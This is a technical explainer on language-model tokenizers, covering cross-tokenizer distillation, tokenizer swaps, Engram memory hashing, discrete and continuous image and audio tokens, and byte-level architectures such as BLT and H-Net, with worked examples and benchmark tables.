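*Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) describes earlier methods that worked around this with approximate matches. One sorts both lists of probabilities from highest to lowest and compares them rank by rank, ignoring which token each probability belongs to. Another pairs tokens with similar spellings.

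In *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025), Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti compare stretches of text instead of tokens. Both models process the same passage, and the program finds the places where both tokenizers happen to make a cut. Between two such places lies a chunk that both models have scored. Suppose the teacher reads " tokenizer" as " token" and "izer", with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, and the student reads it as " tok", "eni" and "zer", with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The two tokenizers agree on no cut inside the word, so the whole word is one chunk:

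teacher: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40
student: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27

A full comparison would need the probability of every other chunk that might have come next, and there are infinitely many. The method therefore compares only two outcomes, this chunk or anything else. The teacher's probabilities are 0.40 and 0.60, and the student's are 0.27 and 0.73. With the formula above and natural logarithms, the loss is 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.27) + 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.73), or about 0.04. The loss is zero only when both models give the chunk the same probability.

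This method gives the student less information than ordinary distillation, which supplies a probability for every vocabulary entry at each step. The student learns that " tokenizer" should have been more likely, but not what probabilities the teacher assigned to the alternatives. Also training the student to match the teacher's internal vectors at the ends of chunks can partly compensate.

Singh, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface*, use bytes to connect a teacher and a student that have different tokenizers. They convert the teacher's predictions into byte probabilities with the approximate method of Vieira and colleagues. They also add ten small output layers to the student, alongside its normal token output layer, to predict the next ten bytes. The student trains both to match the teacher's byte probabilities and to predict the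 next token. After training, they remove the ten layers, which leaves an ordinary subword model.

*Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) shows how to calculate directly the probability a model assigns to text that another tokenizer has split. The exact calculation takes little compute when the new vocabulary is a subset of the old, as it is after pruning. It is slower for unrelated vocabularies, for which the paper adds a fast approximation.

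### Moving Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2's tokenizer

Both research groups moved the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.2 3B to the Qwen 2 tokenizer. They started from averaged rows and trained on the same public collection of instructions and answers, using LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the backbone instead of all its weights. The 2025 experiments used about 0.6 billion tokens.

The table covers two of the seven tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit. "Spelling match" is MinED, the earlier method that pairs similar tokens.

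| Training method | MMLU, 2025 | IFEval, 2025 | MMLU, 2026 | IFEval, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 62.4 | 76.6 | 60.50 | 66.31 |
| Next-token prediction only | 60.7 | 65.6 | 57.11 | 26.74 |
| Spelling match | 60.9 | 71.0 | 58.20 | 62.83 |
| Likelihood matching and next-token prediction | 61.8 | 74.1 | 58.86 | 58.51 |
| Likelihood matching only | 61.6 | 76.3 | not tested | not tested |
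| Byte-level interface | not tested | not tested | 58.29 | 30.58 |

All the methods shown kept MMLU scores within about three and a half points of the original model's, but scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, varied far more. With the byte-level interface, the model kept nearly all of its MMLU score but lost more than half of its IFEval score, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the drop.

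Singh, Wu and colleagues conclude that their byte-level objective doesn't sufficiently preserve the structured output that instructions require. The table suggests that the objective wasn't the only cause. Plain next-token training scored 65.6 on IFEval in the first group's experiments and 26.74 in the second's, so some difference in training or testing had a very large effect even without the byte-level objective. The second group also left out likelihood matching on its own, which had done best in 2025.

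The scores also depend on the test set-up. On a set of school mathematics problems, the instruction-trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, scores 6.1% in the 2025 paper and 51.48% in the 2026 paper. It is therefore safer to compare scores within each paper than between the two.

Likelihood matching does not always preserve instruction following either. When Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti moved Gemma 2 2B to the same Qwen tokenizer, its IFEval score fell from 62.5 to 53.2. Both groups also tried moving models to bytes, which caused much larger losses.

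The same techniques can transfer abilities to a smaller model with a different tokenizer. In the 2025 paper, an untuned Gemma 2 2B learned from an 8-billion-parameter Llama specialized in mathematics. It scored 70.2% on the school problems when trained with both likelihood matching and next-token prediction, and 67.2% with next-token prediction alone. The teacher scored 88.9%. Most of the gain thus came from the training data rather than from the teacher's probabilities.

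### How early layers put words back together

A backbone trained on one vocabulary can work with another, partly because much of the backbone seems to process words and concepts rather than the tokens themselves.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues noticed that a model's first layers helped combine the pieces of a word into a representation of its meaning, and named this "de-tokenization". Kaplan and colleagues studied it in *From Tokens to Words* (2024). According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), Kaplan's group fed a model words of several tokens, took a single internal vector from a middle layer and tested whether the model could recover the whole word from it. They concluded that assembling words from pieces is a core process in language models, and described the result as an inner lexicon, a store of words separate from the tokenizer's vocabulary.

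*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traced the start of this process in twelve models on English text. In the first layer, a few attention heads carry a weak signal from the preceding token to the last token of the word. The layer's feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, then combines that signal with the last token's embedding. The process works the same way for words of two to six tokens, and most of it happens in the first 6% to 30% of layers. In a 64-layer model like Qwen3.8-27B, that would be roughly the first 4 to 19 layers.

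If a new tokenizer supplies "Geschwindigkeit" as one token instead of four, the early layers have less to assemble, but the later layers can still receive something close to the vector they received before. This would also explain why averaging works as a starting point, since an average of the pieces' embeddings is a rough substitute for what the early layers would have computed. None of these studies tested a model after a tokenizer swap, so the link is an inference. It also fits only part of the evidence, since Mistral's large loss in Russian shows that a backbone can't always recover from unfamiliar pieces without training.

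### Engram, a memory addressed by tokens

Some recent designs make the backbone depend much more directly on the tokenizer. Engram, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2026, is a large table of learned vectors that a model reads from partway through its layers. A hash function, which scrambles its input into a seemingly random number in a fixed range, turns the integers of the last few tokens into a row number. The model retrieves that row, calculates how much weight to give it and adds the result to its internal vector.

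Looking up table rows by a hash of token IDs lets a model store common phrases without devoting computation to them, but ties the table to one tokenizer. Lim and Chieu (2026), in *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module*, use the phrase "This is Genghis Khan" as an example. The tokenizer of the small open model SmolLM2 splits "Genghis" into " Gen", "gh" and "is", while OpenAI's cl100k_base splits it into " G", "eng" and "his". The token IDs differ, so the hash points to different rows. After a tokenizer swap, whatever the model had stored about Genghis Khan would still be in the table, but in rows the model no longer looks up, and adding rows to the embedding table would not fix this.

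Lim and Chieu's solution is to calculate the address from bytes. Their hash gives each byte a number and multiplies it by a power of a fixed base that depends on its position. Suppose "a" counts as 1, "b" as 2, and the base is 10. The string "aba" then has the value 1 × 10³ + 2 × 10² + 1 × 10 = 1,210. The program stores a value for each token and shifts it by the number of bytes that follow:

"ab" + "a": 120 × 10 + 10 = 1,210
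"a" + "ba": 10 × 100 + 210 = 1,210

Both ways of splitting the string therefore lead to the same row. The real program takes the remainder after dividing by the table's size, so unrelated strings occasionally share a row. Because the program stores token values in advance, the calculation takes about as much compute as DeepSeek's version.

Lim and Chieu first checked whether the new hash hurt performance. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 32 billion tokens with each type of Engram. The average score on nine benchmarks was 0.612 with the byte-based hash, 0.605 with the original hash, and 0.556 without Engram.

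They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with cl100k_base, froze its Engram table and attached it to a new 0.7-billion-parameter model that used SmolLM2's tokenizer. The small model scored 0.584 on average with an error of 0.811 bits per byte, against 0.560 and 0.821 for an identical model without the table. The gains are small and come from single training runs, but they show that a table can be useful with a tokenizer it was not trained with. Lim and Chieu trained the small model from scratch rather than replacing the tokenizer of a finished Engram model, which would be the harder test.

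### Tokenizer changes between releases

Leading developers change their tokenizers fairly often. OpenAI expanded its vocabulary from about 100,000 entries in cl100k_base to 200,019 in o200k_base, which it released in 2024. Meta replaced the BPE implementation it used in Llama 2 with byte-level BPE in Llama 3. Qwen's vocabulary grew from about 151,000 entries in Qwen3 to 248,320, including padding, in Qwen3.5.

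A new vocabulary does not prove that a developer trained a new base model, because the methods above can carry old weights across. An unchanged vocabulary is also inconclusive, because developers can use one tokenizer for any number of separately trained models. According to Shravan, the tokenizer of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B is structurally identical to o200k_base, but this does not show whether the model shares weights with others that use o200k_base. An outsider would need the weights or the developer's account of the training to find out whether two releases share a backbone.

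The term "drop-in replacement" can also mislead. Shravan uses it to describe BrahmicTokenizer-131K as a substitute for o200k_base, which he modified by deleting entries for scripts such as Chinese and Arabic and adding entries for Indian ones. The term refers only to the tokenizer software, which data-processing programs can load without modification. A model that used the new tokenizer would need embedding and output matrices with 131,072 rows instead of 200,019, and would have to learn the new rows.

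### Replacement under the five tests

An ordinary model shows no lasting change under the code test. The byte-level interface requires new layer code only during training, and the finished model doesn't contain those layers.

The result of the shape test depends on vocabulary size, which the developer can choose freely. Tucano 2's matrices shrank by two thirds. But Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues gave each of their new tokenizers 51,865 entries, the same number as Whisper's. Every matrix therefore kept its shape, and comparing the two models' layouts alone would show no difference, even though they had replaced the whole text vocabulary.

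The result of the reuse test falls between the extremes. Without further training, Mistral 7B kept about 95% of its average score on knowledge and reasoning with predicted rows, but only 72% with FOCUS, so the result depends as much on the starting rows as on the backbone. An Engram model with the original hash would do worse, because its table would also become useless.

The answer under the learning test is still no, because even the network of Minixhofer, Ponti and Vulić learns only the embeddings for a tokenizer that someone else supplies. The model has no influence on where that tokenizer splits the text.

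Only the compute test regularly shows a large change, and saving compute is usually the reason for replacing a tokenizer. In Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues' study of 102 languages, the new vocabulary raised the median token length from 2.38 characters to 5.04, so Whisper's decoder needs about half as many steps to write the same transcript.

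## Do image and audio tokens change the architecture?

A new text vocabulary only changes how a model splits data that it could already process. Images and sound are harder to add because a digital photograph is a grid of colour values and a recording is a long series of measurements, rather than strings of characters. Developers have to convert both into something the backbone can process alongside text.

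Language models take in images and audio in two main ways. In the discrete approach, a separately trained network turns the image or recording into integers from a fixed range, and each possible integer gets its own entry in the vocabulary. In the continuous approach, an encoder network turns the image or recording into vectors, which go into the backbone without passing through the vocabulary.

### Vector quantization

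The discrete route relies on vector quantization, which replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, the codebook. A network first divides the image into small square tiles and computes a vector for each. Suppose one tile has the vector (3.2, 0.9) and the codebook has four entries:

| Code | Codebook vector | Squared distance from (3.2, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 11.05 |
| 1 | (4, 0) | 1.45 |
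| 2 | (0, 4) | 19.85 |
| 3 | (4, 4) | 10.25 |

Code 1 is the nearest, so the tile becomes the integer 1. If the text vocabulary has 100 entries, numbered 0 to 99, the image codes can take the numbers 100 to 103, and this tile becomes token 101. To produce an image, the model predicts image tokens one at a time, and a decoder network turns them into pixels.

The original vector differs from the chosen entry by (−0.8, 0.9). Residual vector quantization reduces this error by approximating it with an entry from a second codebook. If the second codebook contains (−1, 1), the two entries add up to (3, 1), and the squared error falls from 1.45 to 0.05.

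With *L* codebooks of *C* entries each, a tile carries *L* × log₂ *C* bits. *LongCat-Next* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a model with eight image codebooks of 16,384 entries. Those 131,072 entries in total give 8 × 14 = 112 bits per tile, whereas a single codebook of the same total size would give 17.

The number of bits in the image codes seems to matter more than how accurately they reconstruct the image features. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?*, gave a language model image codes from one codebook of 16,384 entries, and it averaged 51.2 on eight tests of image understanding. With eight codebooks it averaged 64.0. They then kept only four of the eight, leaving out the first, which holds the coarsest information. The squared reconstruction error was about nine times that of the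 single codebook, but the model still averaged 60.7. The language model receives only the integer codes, not the reconstructed vectors, and learns its own embedding for each code.

### Encoders and connectors

In the continuous approach, an encoder computes a vector for each tile of an image or each short stretch of sound. A connector, often a single matrix, converts these vectors to the length the backbone uses. The converted vectors then enter the sequence between the embeddings of the text tokens. Most multimodal models follow this design, as Harwath, Raj and colleagues note in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026). Developers usually train the encoder and the language model separately before joining them.

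The backbone's layers can stay as they are. The Korean model in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), for example, has a vision encoder and a linear connector but no special attention mechanism for images.

Producing images this way is harder, because softmax needs a finite list of options and the number of possible vectors has no practical limit. Some developers change the backbone to solve this. The model in *MODUS* (2026) has two expert networks within one decoder. One predicts discrete tokens, and the other is trained with a different method, flow matching, to generate continuous images.

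### AnyGPT and Chameleon

Two models from 2024 gave opposite impressions of what the discrete route requires. Zhan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *AnyGPT*, added images, speech and music to the language model Llama 2 7B, and wrote that this relied "exclusively on data-level preprocessing". Their three tokenizers had these dimensions:

| | Image | Speech | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vocabulary entries | 8,192 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
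| Tokens | 32 per image | 50 per second | 200 per second |

Zhan and colleagues added rows to the embedding table and the output layer for the 17,408 new entries and left the rest of the layout unchanged. Their claim is therefore right about the backbone's layout but not about the whole model.

The backbone could stay the same partly because other networks handled the detail. AnyGPT represents an image as 32 codes of 13 bits each, or 52 bytes, which is enough for the main content but little more. When AnyGPT produces an image, a separate image generator fills in the rest. The speech tokenizer has eight codebooks, but the language model handles only codes from the first, which capture the meaning. Another model supplies the other seven and can imitate a speaker from a three-second sample.

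Meta's Chameleon also had image codes in its vocabulary, but its developers changed the attention layers. An attention layer computes how much one position should draw on another by multiplying two vectors, a query from the first position and a key from the second, and passing the resulting scores through softmax. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that text and image tokens compete within one model, and that in large-scale training this can make the internal vectors grow until training breaks down. Chameleon's remedy, QK-Norm, rescales every query and key before the multiplication, so that doubling the length of both vectors leaves their score unchanged instead of quadrupling it.

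Neither account establishes why AnyGPT didn't need this. Zhan and colleagues attribute it to their codes, which discard fine detail. Model size may also have mattered, since AnyGPT has 7 billion parameters and the largest Chameleon has 34 billion. Another possible reason is that AnyGPT started from a trained text model. Putting image codes in the vocabulary can require a change to the backbone, but doesn't always.

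### Discrete models after Chameleon

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence took the discrete route much further in *Emu3.5* (2025). Its model has the same number of layers (64) and vector length (5,120) as Qwen3.8-27B, and mostly follows the standard design for text models. The vocabulary combines 151,854 text entries from a Qwen tokenizer with 131,072 image codes. The rows for the image codes hold 2 × 131,072 × 5,120 numbers, or about 1.34 billion, which is 4% of the model's 34.1 billion parameters.

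Emu3.5 also uses QK-Norm, but this is not a reliable sign that a developer adapted a model to image codes. All the models in Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) use QK-Norm too, and they receive images as continuous vectors.

A separate network with 455 million parameters converts images into tokens for Emu3.5, one for each square of 16 × 16 pixels, so a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image becomes 4,096 tokens. Predicting so many tokens one at a time is slow, so the developers trained the model further to predict an image's tokens in parallel, which made generation about 20 times faster. Emu3.5's results on generating and editing images were comparable to those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

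LongCat-Next has special parts for images and sound at its output, but none in its backbone. The model adds up the embeddings of each tile's eight codes, so the backbone needs only one step per tile. An ordinary output layer can't conveniently predict eight codes from that one step, so Meituan added a small network, the DepthTransformer, to produce them. The model scored 83.1 on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, and beat Qwen3-VL-A3B, a specialized model with continuous inputs.

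With 16 codebooks, the 8-billion-parameter discrete-code model from Zou and colleagues became competitive with Qwen3-VL models, even at reading text in images. This result counts against the previously widespread belief that discrete codes lose too much information for fine visual work.

Most open models still take the continuous route. An and colleagues call fusion with a vision encoder the dominant approach to image understanding. In their survey, none of the 16 models that output only text uses the fully discrete scheme, while nine of the 15 that can also output images, sound or video do. This fits the fact that discrete codes let a model generate an image with the same procedure it uses for text.

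### Backbones that do the encoder's work

Some recent models drop the encoder and feed nearly raw data to the backbone. Most Gemma 4 models have a vision encoder of 150 or 550 million parameters, but the 12-billion-parameter version has only a simple projection with 35 million. The projection converts each tile of 48 × 48 pixels, or 6,912 colour values, to a vector of 3,840 numbers with one matrix multiplication. The model converts sound in the same way, 640 measurements (40 milliseconds) at a time. Google's *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* explains that this lets the backbone take over visual processing.

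Ogata and Nakashima (2026) have since located that processing inside the model. In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, they trained simple classifiers to recognize 31 concepts, such as a cow or a siren, from a model's internal vectors. For images in Gemma 4 12B, accuracy rose from 8.4% at the input to 95.5% at layer 21. In Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, accuracy was already 94.2% at the input. Accuracy for Chameleon's image codes also started low, and it peaked at layer 8. So the backbone may still have to do visual processing even when a model uses a discrete image tokenizer.

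Harwath and colleagues found that the first 12 of Gemma 4 12B's 48 layers process an image or a recording in almost the same way regardless of what else is in the input. When they ran text, images and sound through the early layers separately and combined them only afterwards, the model answered questions that required all three about as well as when it processed them together from the start. The early layers thus work much like an encoder, although the model has no separate encoder.

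Removing the visual encoder makes training less efficient at small scale. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, trained matched series of models with and without one. At the largest training scale in the comparison, models without an encoder needed about 1.6 times as much compute to reach the same error on multimodal data, while text was nearly unaffected. The gap narrowed with scale and, if the trend continues, will close at about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, far less than the roughly 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the large open model Kimi K2.5. But this extrapolates beyond the range they tested, and the gap would close much later on tasks that depend on detailed perception, such as describing photographs.

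### Does the image tokenizer belong to the model?

An image tokenizer can arguably be treated as preprocessing, even though it is a neural network and a text tokenizer is only a list of merges. Both Meituan and Zou et al. trained their image tokenizers first and then froze them, as developers do with BPE. The language model receives only integers, and its training can't change how the tokenizer assigns them. Meituan also found that its audio codes worked with different language models, so it saved compute by training the audio tokenizer with a small Qwen model, which it then discarded.

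The case for counting the network as part of the model is stronger on the continuous route. Some developers train the encoder together with the backbone, so the two sets of weights depend on each other. HyperCLOVA X 32B Think was trained this way, and its encoder adapted to Korean material. The classifier results also show that an encoder can do most of the object recognition before the backbone starts.

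It makes sense to count any learned network needed to handle images or sound as part of the model, and to report separately whether the developer froze it. The Gemma 4 encoders stay frozen while the language model trains and the HyperCLOVA encoder does not, yet both do the same job. If only jointly trained encoders counted, a developer could move an encoder out of the model by changing one training setting.

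Counting the encoders as part of a model increases its stated size. The smallest Gemma 4 model has 455 million parameters in its image and audio encoders and 1.87 billion in its backbone. The largest has 550 million in its encoder and about 29 billion in its backbone, so leaving out the encoder changes the total very little.

### Text as pixels

An image encoder can also replace part of the text tokenizer. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) tested whether a picture could hold a long text in fewer tokens than the text itself, by having a model transcribe pictures of pages.

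Their encoder has about 380 million parameters. It divides a page of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels into 4,096 tiles, processes them in small neighbourhoods, compresses them to 256 vectors, and then compares all parts of the page. Smaller pictures produce as few as 64 vectors. A language model then converts the vectors into text, using about 570 million of its 3 billion parameters at a time.

| Text tokens per image vector | Share of text recovered |
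|---|---|
| Below 10 | about 97% |
| 10 to 12 | about 90% |
| 20 | about 60% |

A page of 900 text tokens could therefore fit into 100 vectors with few errors. But byte-level BPE recovers every byte exactly, and even 97% accuracy is too low for a password or a line of code. DeepSeek-OCR's encoder replaces the tokenizer only for input. The model still outputs ordinary text tokens, so it needs a text vocabulary and output layer.

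Some of DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy may come from guessing words from their context. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) altered words and sentences so that the model could not use their meaning to fill in text it failed to recognize. Its accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%. Traditional text-recognition systems, which work in several separate steps, performed much better on the altered text. DeepSeek-OCR also broke down at around 10,000 text tokens, which is a serious weakness in a method for compressing long texts.

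### Results of the five tests

The table applies the five tests to a text model that a developer extends to images.

| Test | Discrete codes | Encoder and connector | No encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Unchanged in AnyGPT's layers; new attention code in Chameleon and a new output network in LongCat-Next | New modules; backbone layers can stay the same | New input projection, sometimes new attention rules |
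| Shape | More rows in the embedding table and output layer | New matrices beside the old ones | One or more small new matrices |
| Reuse | Old weights work on text if the new rows start well | Old weights work on text exactly as before | Old weights work on text exactly as before |
| Learning | No, if the tokenizer is frozen | Features sometimes, boundaries no | Features yes, boundaries no |
| Compute | Depends on tokens per image | Depends on vectors per image, plus the encoder | Depends on vectors per image |

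The reuse results follow from how the models compute, not from an experiment. An encoder adds nothing to the text vocabulary, so the model's predictions on plain text are unchanged before any further training. New image codes take some probability away from words, and can take a lot if their rows start with random values, as AnyGPT's did. Zhan and colleagues then trained the whole model on the new tokens. Google trained Gemma 4 12B from scratch, so it has no old weights to test.

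In the learning test, "boundaries" are the places where one unit ends and the next begins. Even Gemma 4 12B, which learns all its visual features in the backbone, does not learn these boundaries. It receives images in fixed tiles of 48 × 48 pixels and sound in fixed 40-millisecond pieces.

Compute varies most, with one image taking 32 backbone steps in AnyGPT and 4,096 in Emu3.5 at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. If text is rendered as pixels, the backbone might process a page in a tenth of the usual number of steps, but the encoder must first encode the whole image.

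## What does a byte-level model built from scratch change?

Reading raw bytes lengthens the sequence that the backbone processes, whereas rendering text as pixels can shorten it. "The cat sat on the mat" is six tokens for Qwen3.5 but 22 bytes, and longer English texts show a similar ratio. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) treats 1,792 GPT-2 tokens as roughly equivalent to 8,192 bytes, or about 4.6 bytes per token.

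A backbone that takes one step per byte therefore needs about 4.6 times as many steps. The computation for attention grows faster, because each position attends to all the positions before it. There are about 1.6 million such pairs of positions with 1,792 tokens and 33.6 million with 8,192 bytes, or 21 times as many. Making attention more efficient solves only part of the problem. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) point out in *Byte Latent Transformer* that most of the computation in a large model happens in the feed-forward layers, which also run at every position.

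A byte-level model has a much smaller embedding table and output layer. With 256 entries, each of these matrices in Qwen3.8-27B would shrink from 1.27 billion numbers to 1.3 million, which would save nearly all of the output layer's 2.5 billion FLOP per token. But each step through the backbone takes roughly 50 billion FLOP, so a piece of text that takes about 53 billion FLOP to process as one token would take about 230 billion as 4.6 bytes.

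A developer can build a flat byte model, which runs the backbone on every byte, or group the bytes into patches and run the backbone once per patch.

### ByT5 and MambaByte

ByT5 (2021) kept the Transformer, the standard language model architecture, but replaced its tokens with bytes. According to Pagnoni and colleagues, it handled noisy text better and was competitive with subword models trained on four times as much data, but it needed a lot of compute.

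MambaByte (2024) also took one step per byte but replaced attention with Mamba layers. These layers carry a memory of fixed size from one position to the next, so the compute they need grows in proportion to the length of the text. At 350 million parameters, MambaByte predicted text better than byte-level Transformers that used the same compute.

Flat byte-level models still didn't match subword models. Hwang and colleagues trained several models on the same English text with the same compute per byte. The subword Transformer reached an error of 0.756 bits per byte, compared with 0.845 for a flat Mamba model and 0.859 for a flat byte Transformer. Much of this gap comes from size. Because the flat models run a step for every byte, they could have only around 200 million parameters at that level of compute. The subword model had 760 million. A flat byte Transformer with more than twice the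 compute per byte only reached 0.845.

### Byte Language Models, a flat design from 2026

In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked whether the extra steps could be useful rather than just adding computation. Their models keep byte resolution in every layer and range from 200 million to 3 billion parameters. The layers follow Qwen3.5's design, and the subword models in the comparison use the same layers with a vocabulary of 49,152 entries. The byte models' vocabulary has exactly 256 entries, including special tokens. This works because 13 byte values never occur in valid UTF-8, so they can mark turns and padding.

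They made two main additions for bytes:

- For the first 30% of training, the model reads the average of four neighbouring embeddings and predicts the next four bytes without regard to their order. It gets through four times as much text in this phase, or 1.9 times as much over the whole run (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1).
- A hash of the last five to eight bytes selects extra vectors from tables with 131,072 rows in total, and the model combines these with the byte's own embedding. Engram uses a similar lookup for tokens, but partway through the layers.

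With the same number of parameters, the byte models had lower error than the subword models at every scale, but with the same training compute they had higher error. The main comparison gave the byte models an advantage, because only they received the two additions, which helped both kinds of model but helped byte models more.

The gap at equal compute narrows as compute grows. If Wang and colleagues' fitted curves continued to hold, the byte models would catch up at about 10²¹ FLOP, or about 6 × 10²¹ if the subword models had both additions too. These figures are sensitive to small errors in the fits.

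Another experiment suggests that the byte models' advantage at equal size comes largely from their extra computation. Wang and colleagues ran the layers of subword models four times with the same weights, so that they used about as much computation on a text as byte models. This closed most of the gap in prediction error, and the looped subword models answered questions better than the byte models.

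They also tried to reduce the computation the byte models need by using sparse experts. Each layer then contains 64 small networks, of which eight run for a given byte, plus one that always runs. A model with 5.4 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active at each step, had a lower error than an ordinary subword model with 3 billion parameters and scored similarly on questions. However, the byte model stores more weights, and the subword model had no experts.

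### The Byte Latent Transformer

Hierarchical byte models put a small network on each side of the backbone. A local encoder reads every byte, a pooling step turns each patch of bytes into one vector, the backbone processes the patch vectors, and a local decoder converts its output back into bytes. The designs differ mainly in where they place patch boundaries. MegaByte (2023) cuts after a fixed number of bytes, so it may split the same word differently in different places. SpaceByte (2024) cuts after spaces and similar characters.

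Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, or BLT, starts a patch where the text becomes hard to predict. A separate byte-level model with 100 million parameters reads the text first and gives each possible next byte *v* a probability *p*(*v*). Its uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log₂ *p*(*v*)

If eight bytes are equally likely, the entropy *H* is 3 bits. If one byte has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, it is 0.08 bits. In the basic version, a new patch starts wherever *H* exceeds a threshold. In the name "George R.R. Martin", the entropy exceeded the threshold only at "G" and the first "e", so the name became two patches, "G" and "eorge R.R. Martin".

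The threshold determines the average patch length, so a developer can set it to produce patches averaging 4.5, 6 or 8 bytes. The developer can also change it after training. Pagnoni and colleagues lowered it from 0.6 to 0.1 in their 8-billion-parameter model, which improved its scores but required more backbone steps.

In repetitive text, such as multiple-choice questions, repeated phrases became so predictable that the patches grew longer and longer. To limit this in the largest run, Pagnoni and colleagues cleared the small model's context at every new line and looked for jumps in entropy from one byte to the next instead of high values.

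The local encoder pools each patch by forming a query from the patch's bytes and attending only to those bytes. The decoder forms a query at each byte position, uses it to attend to the patch vectors, and then predicts the next byte from 256 options.

### Learned boundaries in H-Net

BLT's small model never learns whether its boundaries help the main model. H-Net, the design that Hwang and colleagues introduced, trains the boundaries together with everything else. It processes text as follows:

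1. The encoder, made of four Mamba layers, computes a vector *x*ₜ for each byte.
2. Two learned matrices turn neighbouring vectors into a query, *q*ₜ = *W*_q *x*ₜ, and a key, *k*ₜ₋₁ = *W*_k *x*ₜ₋₁. The boundary score measures how far apart they point: *p*ₜ = ½ (1 − cos(*q*ₜ, *k*ₜ₋₁)). A score of 0.5 or more makes a boundary.
3. The program keeps the vectors at the boundaries and drops the rest. Each vector it keeps can still carry information about earlier bytes, because the encoder has already read them.
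4. The backbone, an ordinary Transformer, processes the shortened sequence.
5. A smoothing step blends each output *z*ⱼ with the previous result, in proportion to its boundary score *P*ⱼ: *z̄*ⱼ = *P*ⱼ *z*ⱼ + (1 − *P*ⱼ) *z̄*ⱼ₋₁.
6. The program repeats each blended vector until the next boundary and adds the encoder's vector for each byte. Four more Mamba layers then predict the next byte.

For example, if *q*ₜ is (3, 4) and *k*ₜ₋₁ is (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the score is 0.02, so there is no boundary. If *k*ₜ₋₁ is (−4, 0), the cosine is −0.6 and the score is 0.8, so a patch begins.

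The smoothing addresses the same problem that keeps BPE outside the training of subword models. A boundary is a yes-or-no decision, so without smoothing, raising its score from 0.70 to 0.71 changes nothing. With smoothing, the increase slightly changes the vectors the decoder receives, so its effect on the model's predictions can be measured during training. When Hwang and colleagues removed the smoothing, the patch lengths fluctuated wildly and the model's predictions were worse.

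Prediction error alone doesn't tell the model how much to compress. It could keep nearly every byte, which would be expensive, or so few that it lost information. A second term in the training objective, the ratio loss, therefore steers it towards a target of *N* bytes per patch:

ratio loss = *N*/(*N* − 1) × [(*N* − 1)*FG* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *G*)]

*F* is the fraction of bytes that start a patch, and *G* is the average boundary score. With *N* = 6, the loss is 1 when both equal 1/6 and rises to 1.8 when both equal 1/2. It rises only to 1.2 as both approach zero, so this term penalizes too many boundaries more heavily than too few. Its weight in the total objective is just 0.03, so the target is loose. H-Net's target was six bytes per patch, and it settled at about 4.8.

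The backbone can be another H-Net, which groups the patches into larger ones. In this two-stage version, the inner patches sometimes cover phrases like "the backbone" or "such as".

### One sentence under each rule

In the table, a vertical bar marks each place where the backbone takes a new step before the model predicts what follows. The table omits the step at the start of the text. The BLT row assumes that the small model's predictions are uncertain at the start of "cat" and during the first two letters of "sat", then become confident because the sentence is familiar. The H-Net rows follow the typical pattern each research group reported.

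| Rule | "The cat sat on the mat" |
|---|---|
| BPE (Qwen3.5) | The \| cat\| sat\| on\| the\| mat |
| Every four bytes | The \|cat \|sat \|on t\|he m\|at |
| After spaces | The \|cat \|sat \|on \|the \|mat |
| BLT, with assumed entropies | The \|cat \|s\|at on the mat |
| H-Net, original | The \|cat \|sat \|on \|the \|mat |
| H-Net, retrained in 2026 | The c\|at s\|at o\|n t\|he m\|at |

Hwang and colleagues' one-stage model mostly placed its boundaries at spaces, although no rule required this. This is a sensible use of compute, since the first letter of a word is usually the hardest to predict. The last row comes from *SOMBRERO* (Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues, 2026), which trained its own H-Net. That model's boundaries tended to fall on the first letter of a word, so the new backbone step could help predict the second letter but not the first. The same formula can thus produce quite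 different patches in different training runs.

### Comparisons at equal compute

Hwang and colleagues trained every model in the table on the same text, with nearly the same number of FLOPs per byte within each size class. The scores are averages over seven tests of language understanding and reasoning.

| Model | Error, smaller size | Score, smaller size | Error, larger size | Score, larger size |
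|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword Transformer | 0.756 | 53.3 | 0.730 | 55.5 |
| H-Net, fixed-length patches | 0.780 | 51.6 | not tested | not tested |
| H-Net, patches from spaces | 0.755 | 53.4 | 0.726 | 57.1 |
| H-Net, learned patches | 0.755 | 53.6 | 0.728 | 56.2 |
| H-Net, two learned stages | 0.743 | 55.5 | 0.715 | 58.2 |

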